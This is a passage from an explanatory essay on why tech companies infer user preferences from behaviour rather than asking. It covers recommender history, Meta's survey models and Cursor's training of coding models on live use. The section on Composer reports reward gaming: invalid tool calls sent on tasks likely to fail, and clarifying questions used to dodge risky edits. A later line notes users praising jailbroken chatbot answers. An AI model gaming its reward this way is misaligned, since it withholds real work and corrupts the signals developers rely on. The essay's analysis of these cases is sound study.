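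These results apply to survey answers as well as clicks. A company can reuse an answer indefinitely, and if people are similar enough, a few answers can stand in for many. The economics of data therefore explains why companies want a lot of data better than why they observe people instead of asking them. But behavioural logs build up without anyone requesting them, and they may later help with questions nobody had thought of at the time.

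### Zuboff's account of surplus data

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies deliberately collect more data than their services need. She calls the extra data "behavioral surplus". In her account, Google first used search logs to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, it found that it could also use them to predict which ads people would click. Companies turn this surplus into predictions to sell to advertisers, which gives them a reason to observe more of people's lives and eventually to steer their behaviour. On this view, companies avoid asking because people could refuse.

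A site needs dates, a name and a payment to book a hotel room in Lisbon. It does not need a record that the traveller spent two minutes looking at a more expensive hotel, but that record might help it suggest a better room next time. The line between data the service needs and surplus data is hard to draw because much of what looks like surplus could later improve the product.

Other critics dispute Zuboff's diagnosis. Evgeny Morozov, reviewing the book in *The Baffler*, objected that ordinary competition for profit would explain what she attributes to surveillance. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), argued that she takes the advertising industry's claims about its persuasive power too seriously, and that monopoly is the bigger problem. Both objections are compatible with much of what she says about collection, since a company may gather surplus data to sell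 ads even if the ads don't work very well.

Some also argue that users get something in return for their data. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti describe people as getting Gmail partly in exchange for exclusive rights to their data. The example of Ana and Ben weakens this argument, because a person may accept a poor bargain when others have already given away most of that person's privacy.

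### What each revenue model rewards

Zuboff's argument is mainly about advertising. A company that funds its assistant with ads profits from knowing that the traveller is about to book a trip and which advertisers would pay to reach them. It can do so without handing over any data, by selling targeted advertising space, which Bergemann and colleagues describe as an indirect sale of information. Whether the room suits the traveller matters to the company mainly because it affects whether the traveller comes back.

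A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same from a customer who books one trip as from one who books ten, and each request adds to its computing costs. It therefore has less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to identify customers who are dissatisfied but haven't complained, before they cancel. A company that charges per use earns more with each task, so it benefits from knowing what other tasks the customer might give it. If it charges by the amount of text, it also earns a little from each question it asks, so it may ask too many.

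A company that earns commission on bookings can make more money if it knows how much a traveller could be persuaded to spend. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that AI agents recommended more expensive options to users they inferred were wealthy than to poorer ones, even when both asked for the cheapest. Setting a numerical price limit nearly eliminated the difference for most of the capable models. A company paid by commission would profit from this tendency even if it had not designed its agent to behave this way.

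In the Lisbon calculation, advertising would probably reduce the company's share of the user's gain and increase its loss from abandoned sessions, since a user who leaves sees no more ads. But advertising doesn't rule out asking, because answers that predict use are worth money to an advertising company too. TikTok carries ads and surveys its users, and Yu and colleagues report that the share of respondents who like their videos closely tracks the app's number of daily users.

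### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

There are at least four explanations for why developers infer so much about what users want, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Asking costs too much | If answering becomes easier or cheaper, developers ask more, even if answers are no more accurate |
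| Behaviour predicts better | Developers infer even when answers are free, but ask wherever answers predict better |
| Behavioural data bring in advertising revenue | Developers keep collecting data after users have answered, and collect less for products without ads |
| Users dislike being asked | Users turn questions off when they can, even easy ones that would help them |

Users answer more often when answering takes less effort. The number of ratings rose sharply when Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs, according to *Simple Surveys* (2019). Making answers easier to give should also lead developers to ask more questions, but even chat assistants still ask few.

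The evidence on prediction is mixed. Ellis and Huang found that choices had only a small advantage over written instructions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Their written comments were more useful, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. Specific requests may therefore be a better guide than a general questionnaire. If developers cared most about prediction, one would expect them to seek out such requests.

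Advertising can't be the whole explanation. Google's internal coding assistant is a tool for employees, yet Nam and colleagues still looked for ways to infer what its users thought, so that they could find failures and collect training data. A better test would compare the free and paid versions of one assistant. If both log the same actions, advertising may explain how the company uses the logs but not why it keeps them.

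There is little direct evidence that users dislike being asked questions. Chang and colleagues cite *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, by Zhao, Harper and colleagues, for the finding that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction, but that field experiment, with 1,508 users, was designed to compare six recommendation algorithms. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) describes "negotiation fatigue" from repeated privacy questions as a risk to design around.

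Google's developers rated only 0.6% of the assistant's messages, although a rating takes one click. They wrote negative follow-ups about twelve times as often, even though these take more effort. A rating mostly helps the company, while a complaint can get the developer a better answer straight away. People may therefore mind answering a question much less when their answer improves what they are about to receive, as it would with a question about the Lisbon budget.

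## How recommender systems moved from ratings to behaviour, and back to surveys

Recommender systems moved from ratings to behaviour, and then in the mid-2010s several large platforms went back to asking users through short surveys. If developers infer what users want because asking is burdensome, these changes should follow changes in that burden. Some do, but Netflix turned away from ratings when it already had billions of them.

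### Reading time instead of ratings

By 1994 Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups, had more than 8,000 groups and about 100 megabytes of new messages a day. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that helped readers choose among these messages, using what researchers call collaborative filtering. Readers rated messages from 1 to 5. A server then predicted how much a reader would like a new message by combining other people's ratings of it, giving more weight to people who had agreed with that reader before.

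In an earlier version, endorsing an article meant opening a menu and a window, which took only seconds but was still much slower than moving on to the next article. To make rating easier, GroupLens's designers reduced it to a click or a keystroke or two. Resnick and colleagues still expected too few ratings, because a rating mostly helps other readers, and each person does best by waiting for somebody else to read an article first. In a pilot test, four people gave up on a busy film group because none of them was willing to read even a quarter of its articles. Resnick and colleagues suggested rewarding people who rate, or withholding predictions from those who don't.

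*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reports on a seven-week public trial in which 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings, about 190 each. In busy groups, they rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles. They often read an article without rating it, although rating took at most one extra keystroke. Informal feedback suggested that people preferred not to think about which number to give, and a better button can't remove that effort. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks.

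Since 1994, the software had been recording how long people spent on each article, but the servers had not used the data. Konstan and colleagues found that people spent longer on articles they rated highly, regardless of the articles' length. Predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, and reading time was available for many more articles.

Miller, Konstan and Riedl wrote in their patent, *System, method, and article of manufacture for generating implicit ratings*, that inferring ratings would make a recommender system "zero cost to users". They pointed out that people otherwise had to rate dozens of articles before getting any useful predictions. In their simplest conversion, up to 16 seconds of reading counted as a rating of 1, and 17 to 27 seconds as a 2. They derived this kind of conversion table by averaging the time people spent reading the articles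 they had given each rating, so they still needed some explicit ratings to interpret the behaviour.

GroupLens is good evidence that the burden of asking leads developers to infer what users want. Its researchers asked users first and made answering about as easy as it could be, then turned to slightly less accurate data because too few people answered.

### Turning viewing counts into preferences

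Reading time is easy to compare with a rating when the same people supply both. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) dealt with a case with no ratings. The researchers were building recommendations for a digital television service and could not ask viewers what they thought. They had four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering roughly 17,000 programmes.

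Hu and colleagues' raw data recorded how many times each viewer u had watched all of each programme i. This count, r_ui, is 0.7 if the viewer watched 70% of one showing and 2 if they watched it in full twice. Hu and colleagues argued that these counts shouldn't be treated like star ratings, because a person may watch a film they love only once and a series they quite like every week. A higher count mainly makes it less likely that the viewing was an accident.

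They therefore split each count into two numbers. The preference p_ui is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence c_ui measures how far to trust that preference:

c_ui = 1 + αr_ui

They found that α = 40 worked well. This gives a weight of 1 to no viewing, 41 to one full viewing and 81 to two. For the television data, where some counts ran into the hundreds, they used a logarithmic weight, which grows more slowly.

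The model describes each viewer by a list of numbers, x_u, and each programme by a list of the same length, y_i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted preference. To find the lists, the method minimises

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ(Σ |x_u|² + Σ |y_i|²)

The first sum adds up the squared prediction errors, giving more weight to those where confidence is high. The second part discourages extreme values, which would fit the past too closely. If the programme lists are held fixed, an exact formula gives the best list for every viewer, and the same works for programmes when the viewer lists are fixed. The method alternates between these two steps, usually about ten times, until the lists barely change.

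The first sum runs over every pair of viewer and programme, including the ones with no viewing. Only 32 million of the roughly 5 billion pairs had any viewing, so more than 99% of the observations were zeros. Systems based on ratings can usually ignore the films a person hasn't rated, because the rated ones include both good and bad scores. A viewing log without its zeros would contain only apparent likes. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the zeros, but gave them very little weight because a zero could mean that the viewer disliked the programme, had never heard of it or was out that evening.

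Suppose there are only two viewers and two programmes, a crime series and a documentary. Mia has watched the series twice and has never watched the documentary. Tom has watched each once.

| | Crime series | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | p = 1, c = 81 | p = 0, c = 1 |
| Tom | p = 1, c = 41 | p = 1, c = 41 |

In a simplified case where each list contains a single number and λ is zero, the best fit predicts a preference of 0.95 for Mia and the documentary, so the system recommends it to her. Her recorded preference is 0, but contradicting it adds only about 0.9 to the total error, while an equally large mistake about one of Tom's viewings would add 37. If all four observations had the same weight, the prediction for Mia would be 0.45.

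Suppose Mia presses a thumbs-down button, and the system gives this as much weight as one full viewing. The prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.48. Without the button, the system has the same record for Mia whether she dislikes the documentary or doesn't know it exists. With thousands of other programmes to compare, it would have more ways to tell her taste from Tom's, but would still have to guess what each zero meant.

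Hu and colleagues tested the method on the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes that a person had already watched. They measured how far down each person's recommendation list the programmes they watched appeared. A random list would put them 50% of the way down on average, and a list ranked by popularity put them at 16.5%. Using 100 numbers to describe each viewer and each programme, the method reached 8.6%. It reached 10.5% without the confidence weights, and 13.4% when it treated the raw counts as preferences. Much of the improvement over the popularity list therefore came from how they interpreted the viewing data.

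The viewing log was easy to collect, but Hu and colleagues had to make many assumptions about what it meant. People leave the television on while they sleep or do something else, so they halved the weight of the third programme in a row on the same channel and removed nearly all the weight of the fifth. They also suspected that several people shared the busiest sets, because having more viewing data did not make predictions for those sets much better.

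They also acknowledged that their test measured how well the method predicted what people would watch, whereas a recommender is supposed to find things people wouldn't have watched otherwise. They saw no good way to measure that without studying and surveying users in depth.

### YouTube changes its measure three times

YouTube once let viewers rate videos from one to five stars. In 2009, a chart in YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the vast majority of videos had five stars. Viewers rated videos they loved and mostly ignored the rest. If nearly every rating is the same, ratings can hardly change what the site recommends, so they have little value under the value-of-information rule. YouTube asked its users whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would work better, and later adopted like and dislike buttons.

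The recommendations relied heavily on clicks. In a 2021 post, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it has footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan clicks on several more videos like this before finding the footage, and the system counts each click in the video's favour even though the video was disappointing.

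YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It accepted the loss because it believed watch time was a better guide to what viewers valued. But people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it, and watch time counts those hours for more than a short video that taught them something.

YouTube then went back to asking viewers. It surveys them about videos they have watched, again using one to five stars, and counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendations had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube judges partly by surveys and partly by shares, likes and dislikes. The old star ratings covered only videos that people had chosen to rate, while surveys can also reach viewers who would not have rated a video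 unprompted.

### Netflix has plenty of ratings and uses them less

When Netflix mainly sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign it had that a customer had watched a film. Streaming gave it a detailed record of what people watched. In 2017 it replaced the five stars with thumbs. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reported that an earlier test of thumbs with hundreds of thousands of users had produced 200% more ratings.

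The simpler scale was only part of the reason. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, many members had misunderstood what the stars were for. Shopping sites average stars to help other customers, but Netflix used them to shape the member's own suggestions. People understood that a thumb would do this, so they expected to benefit from pressing it, just as Google's developers expected to benefit from complaining to their coding assistant.

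Netflix had already begun to rely less on ratings when it made them easier to give. Variety reported in 2017 that Netflix had once held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, saw that members watched silly films more often than the documentaries they rated highly. His example, in Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), was someone who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Yellin told Variety that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

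Netflix replaced the stars beside each title with a "% Match" score based entirely on viewing habits and behaviour. But it still lists ratings, along with viewing history, among the things it uses to choose recommendations.

Viewing records predicted later viewing better than star ratings did, and by relying on them Netflix chose to predict what people would watch on an ordinary evening. This doesn't make a silly film a better recommendation than a documentary. A person who gives a documentary five stars may be reporting what they admired, or what they would like to be in the mood for, while their viewing may mostly reflect how tired they are after work.

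### Which changes were about cost

The burden of asking users explains the GroupLens case well. It explains less about the television service, where Hu and colleagues had no way to ask viewers. At YouTube, star ratings failed because nearly all of them were the same, and the later move from clicks to watch time was unrelated to asking because both are behavioural signals. Netflix had a great many ratings and a new way to collect three times as many, but it still gave behaviour more weight.

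The explanation based on prediction better fits both these later changes and YouTube's return to surveying users after it found that watch time did not reflect their regrets.

The cost of asking users is hard to separate completely from how well their answers predict, because a system that gets few answers will predict badly from them. *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems* gives both lower cost and much larger quantities as reasons to work with implicit feedback. One rating may be more informative than one viewing, but a system with three ratings and 300 viewings per person will probably predict better from the viewings. Scarcity is a weaker explanation at Netflix, because so many of its members had rated dozens of titles. The reasons also come from the companies themselves, and it is more flattering for them to say publicly that behaviour predicts better than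 to say that using it keeps people watching.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

GroupLens needed ratings from a large share of its readers, but a modern platform can manage with far fewer answers. It shows a short survey to a small random sample of users, often a single question about the video or post they have just seen. It then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the item and how the user behaved. The platform uses this model to estimate the answers it didn't collect, and ranks items partly by those estimates. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against them.

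The number of survey answers needed to train the model doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of users, so a larger platform can survey each person less often. Surveying a random sample of users also reduces a bias in behavioural data, where a small minority of users often produces most of the clicks and comments.

But the method still depends on passive inference. The model predicts how a user who hasn't been asked would answer, largely from that person's behaviour and the behaviour of others. A platform that stopped keeping logs would have far less to predict from. The survey answers it collects mainly help it interpret those logs, as ratings helped Miller, Konstan and Riedl interpret reading times.

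For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) held a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms, and looked for public evidence for each claim discussed. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers of this kind. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still be useful across billions of recommendations, but they give little information about how any one person would answer.

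Answers also depend heavily on the wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. Participants found it hard to get any answer except four or five on a five-point scale, just as YouTube had in 2009. YouTube tried to avoid this with a survey whose options ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three degrees of good in between.

Companies can also word survey questions to suit a decision they want to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could try different questions until it finds a harmless-sounding one that justifies a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the question served partly to support a judgement Facebook had already reached.

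Settings are another way to ask people what they want, such as letting them block a topic or see less of something. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. One platform raised the share as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find and prompting people to use them. Some workshop participants thought an AI assistant could help by letting people describe what they want in their own words. Others doubted that people who don't use simple controls would make the effort to write a description.

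### Whether surveys bring people back

Platforms care whether surveys improve *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back. Most platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, comments and time spent. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that this increases retention compared with showing posts in chronological order. In 2020, for example, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The normal feeds also took account of quality and many other things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

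The evidence for surveys was weaker. Cunningham and colleagues state in their abstract that platforms can increase retention further by asking people what they want to see, but they are more cautious in the section on this point. They knew of no clear public evidence for the claim. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention.

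In January 2026, Meta described a small model for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, that it trains on survey answers. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for people who don't respond. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of how each person will behave.

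Meta first used the answers to test its older rules for inferring interest. Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos these rules classed as matching their interests did so. The new model raised this figure, known as precision, to 63.2%, and raised the share of matching videos identified from 45.4% to 66.1%.

| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of matching videos found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
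| Overall accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that viewers said yes to about 39% of the videos. A rule that predicted "no" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules. Passive inference failed here even though the company had a great deal of behavioural data. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't match the viewer's interests.

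Meta then ran an *A/B test*, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. More than 10 million users took part. When the survey model was one input to the ranking, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

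The better survey ratings are encouraging because they show that viewers noticed a difference in what they were asked about. But if the test used the same question that the model had learned to predict, better ratings were also the most expected result.

### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta designed a survey question to predict retention. After a video, they asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers for two other questions, which asked whether the video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time. The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

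They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time when it used behaviour, demographics and information about the video. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded activity, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

Adding one answer improved on a baseline that already included each person's activity from that day and the previous 28 days. This goes against the idea that behaviour always predicts better than what people say. Asking may therefore help even a company that cares only about whether people return, as long as it asks the right question.

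Most people never see the survey, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict the answer. If the predicted probability p of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video's ranking score gets a fixed bonus. If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β(0.38 − p), where β sets the penalty's strength, so videos with a lower p lose more. If p is between the two thresholds, the score doesn't change. They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the negative predictions would be correct, so the system also demotes a fair number of videos that people would have come back for.

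In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions in every 10,000. The margin of error was 0.026%, so the true effect could be close to zero. The share of videos that people liked rose by 0.169%, and the share they skipped fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with reports of content falling by 1.36% and uses of the "not interested" button by 2.6%. So the model seems to have been better at removing videos that annoyed people than at bringing people back. The gain in retention was also tiny compared with the five-point improvement in prediction. This is not surprising because the prediction used people's real answers, while the ranking relied on estimates of them.

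Two weeks is a short time to test retention. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality measures from people's feeds, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell at first but recovered within three months. The title of the Retentive Relevance paper refers to long-term value, but Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the conference version as "short-horizon retention outcomes".

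Almost all of these measures are Meta's own business metrics. Sessions, likes and engagement matter to a company that sells advertising, and they can rise even if people aren't glad of the extra time. Fewer complaints are better evidence that users benefit, although people can stop complaining without being satisfied. Researchers have separately studied whether feeds give people what they would endorse.

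YouTube has a similar difficulty. Its representative Beaupré told PPC Land that no single metric indicates value well, and that surveys help distinguish satisfaction from time spent. But YouTube measures the long-term value it aims for partly by whether people return.

The choice of survey question matters for the same reason. "Was this video worth your time?" comes fairly close to measuring what a person would endorse. But someone who can't stop watching videos they regret could honestly answer "very likely" to "How likely are you to return?", because the answer is only a forecast. Meta uses more than one kind of survey, and the Reels model relies on the question about interests. But a company that judged its surveys only by how well they predicted retention would keep the question about returning and drop the one about whether the video was worth the user's time.

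## How AI developers train models on what users do

A recommender system chooses among videos that already exist, but the developer of an AI model can use records of users' behaviour to change what the model produces. The developer converts users' actions into a *reward signal*, a score used in training to make the model produce higher-scoring outputs more often.

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, has published unusually detailed accounts of this process. Its tools write code inside the editor where the programmer works, so the company can see what happens to the code afterwards. The fullest account dates from March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, and Cursor's methods may have changed since.

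### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers give feedback by accepting or ignoring suggestions as they work, so they don't have to rate them.

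Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected score of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. These scores penalize interrupting people, since an unwanted suggestion loses a third as many points as a wanted one earns. For a threshold of 10%, the scores would be 0.9 and −0.1, and an unwanted suggestion would lose only a ninth as many points as a wanted one earns. The company chooses the threshold, and users influence it only indirectly. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

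During training, the model varies its behaviour somewhat at random, and the training method makes the choices that scored well more likely. The calculation behind each update is valid only for data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes mean users accepted about 1% more suggestions than before, so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

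GitHub makes less use of users' behaviour for a similar feature in its coding assistant, Copilot. It first trained a model on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. That model was too cautious, partly because pull requests leave out abandoned edits and the order in which people made changes. GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of staff volunteers, and later had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions. It uses ordinary users' behaviour mainly to decide which version to release.

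In GitHub's A/B test for its November release, the new model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If that rate counts only the suggestions shown, users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. A company can raise its acceptance rate by offering less help, which suits some people better than others. Some of GitHub's users had complained that the feature was too eager, while others wanted it to make suggestions sooner.

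### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks, such as fixing a bug across several files. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users.
2. The editor logs how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from these interactions.
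3. Cursor converts the responses into reward signals.
4. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and updates them.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters for the same reason as with Tab. The reward is noisy even with fresh data, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

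Most of Composer's training doesn't involve users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, where the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Jackson and colleagues trained on live use because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real users avoids the errors that a model of the user would introduce.

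Cursor used the live method to improve Composer 1.5 and compared the versions in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates or margins of error. Faster responses might also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. A company that trains on a measure should expect it to improve, as with Meta's survey model for Reels, so the test is better evidence that the method works than that programmers ended up with better software.

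### How Composer gamed the reward

A model games its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what the developer intended. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Failed tasks lowered the score but discarded ones didn't count, so Composer learned to send an invalid tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

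In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but asking too much never lowered the reward. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

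Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and object when they can't. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. That condition is hard to meet, as the clarifying questions show. Each question probably looked reasonable to the person who received it, and many programmers would have answered. The problem was visible in the overall editing rate, which no single user could see.

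### What a question costs inside the reward

For example, suppose an edit scores 1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if they remove it. The faulty reward gives a question 0 and ignores the edit that follows the programmer's answer. A better reward would also count that edit and subtract 0.2 for asking.

| Task | Chance the edit is kept, before and after asking | Edit now | Ask, faulty reward | Ask, better reward |
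|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | 90%, 95% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous request | 40%, 90% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear but very hard request | 40%, 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

Both rewards score editing higher for the clear request and asking higher for the ambiguous one. They differ on the very hard task, where the user's answer wouldn't help. The faulty reward still scores asking higher there, because asking lets the model avoid a likely failure. The score for asking should depend on how useful the user's answer would be, but here it depends on the model's doubts about its own ability.

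The size of the penalty for asking also matters. At 0.05, the model would also ask about the clear request, and above 1 it would guess even when the request was ambiguous. Few developers would set this penalty by measuring how much a question bothers people. In a reward built from behaviour, it depends on which reactions the logs happen to capture. If users answer patiently, the reward records no penalty for the question. If they send an irritated reply or leave, and the reward counts this against the model, then its training also reflects the company's loss from abandoned sessions.

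Other kinds of training can make questions too expensive. In a simulated session with nobody to reply, a question can't improve the result and only uses up time. Cursor also penalises Composer 2 for effort in simulated training, using the formula

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

In this formula, x combines the length of the model's reasoning and messages with its number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort reduces the reward by less than the one before. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the reduction per unit is half its starting size after 3 units and a tenth after 99. Cursor chose this shape because it believes people mind extra effort more on easy tasks. It built this guess about users' patience into the reward before any user had reacted.

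Programmers leave a lot unsaid, so it matters how much training rewards or penalizes a model for asking questions. In CursorBench, a set of test tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, the median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that Cursor examined. Cursor separately tests how its model handles ambiguous requests. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends a similar test of whether an agent asks a clarifying question or guesses when a request lacks detail. Such tests can reveal a badly set reward or penalty more directly than the editing rate can, because a stable editing rate doesn't show whether Composer stopped asking useless questions or useful ones.

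### Learning from complaints in chat

Chatbot users often react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in two public collections of conversations. They read 109 conversations in full and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something that was missing.

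A developer needs software to find this feedback in millions of chats. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. When labeling whole conversations, the model found only about 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback.

They then took 20,000 requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. In one version it saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the complaint. They trained two small, older models to imitate the results. These are the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, with requests from the WildChat collection:

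| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, more complex questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's performance on short questions but worsened it on longer, harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests were already clear and detailed, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow stated ones less closely. If so, passive inference can do harm even when the complaints are genuine, because what a model learns from users who said too little applies poorly to users who said exactly what they wanted.

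Praise was an even worse signal because some users had tricked the model into ignoring its safety rules and then praised it for doing so. A developer who rewarded praised answers would reinforce ignoring those rules.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, also concentrated on dissatisfaction, because there was more of it. In their data, about 12% of conversations contained a dissatisfied message and 5% a satisfied one. They treated each answer that a user had disliked as the worse of a pair. For the better one, they had the model they were training write a new answer with the complaint in view. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

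−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here, x is the conversation, y⁺ is the new answer and y⁻ is the disliked one. π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen earlier copy gives it, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new answer's probability rises relative to the disliked one's, compared with the frozen copy. After each round, the improved model writes new answers for the next.

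DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 58.4. Liu and colleagues had found that training on complaints hurt performance on the same test. A rival method that used answers that satisfied users as the better ones made both models worse.

The users' complaints may not have produced these gains. The method worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. It also worked about as well on a different dataset, where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. The models may have learned mostly to write less like the older chatbot that produced the disliked answers. Some of the improvement also came from longer answers. On another test, the smaller model's win rate rose by 9 percentage points, but by only 3 after a correction for length. GPT-4 had also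 labeled which users were dissatisfied, so its errors became part of the training data.

### Deciding which complaints to learn from

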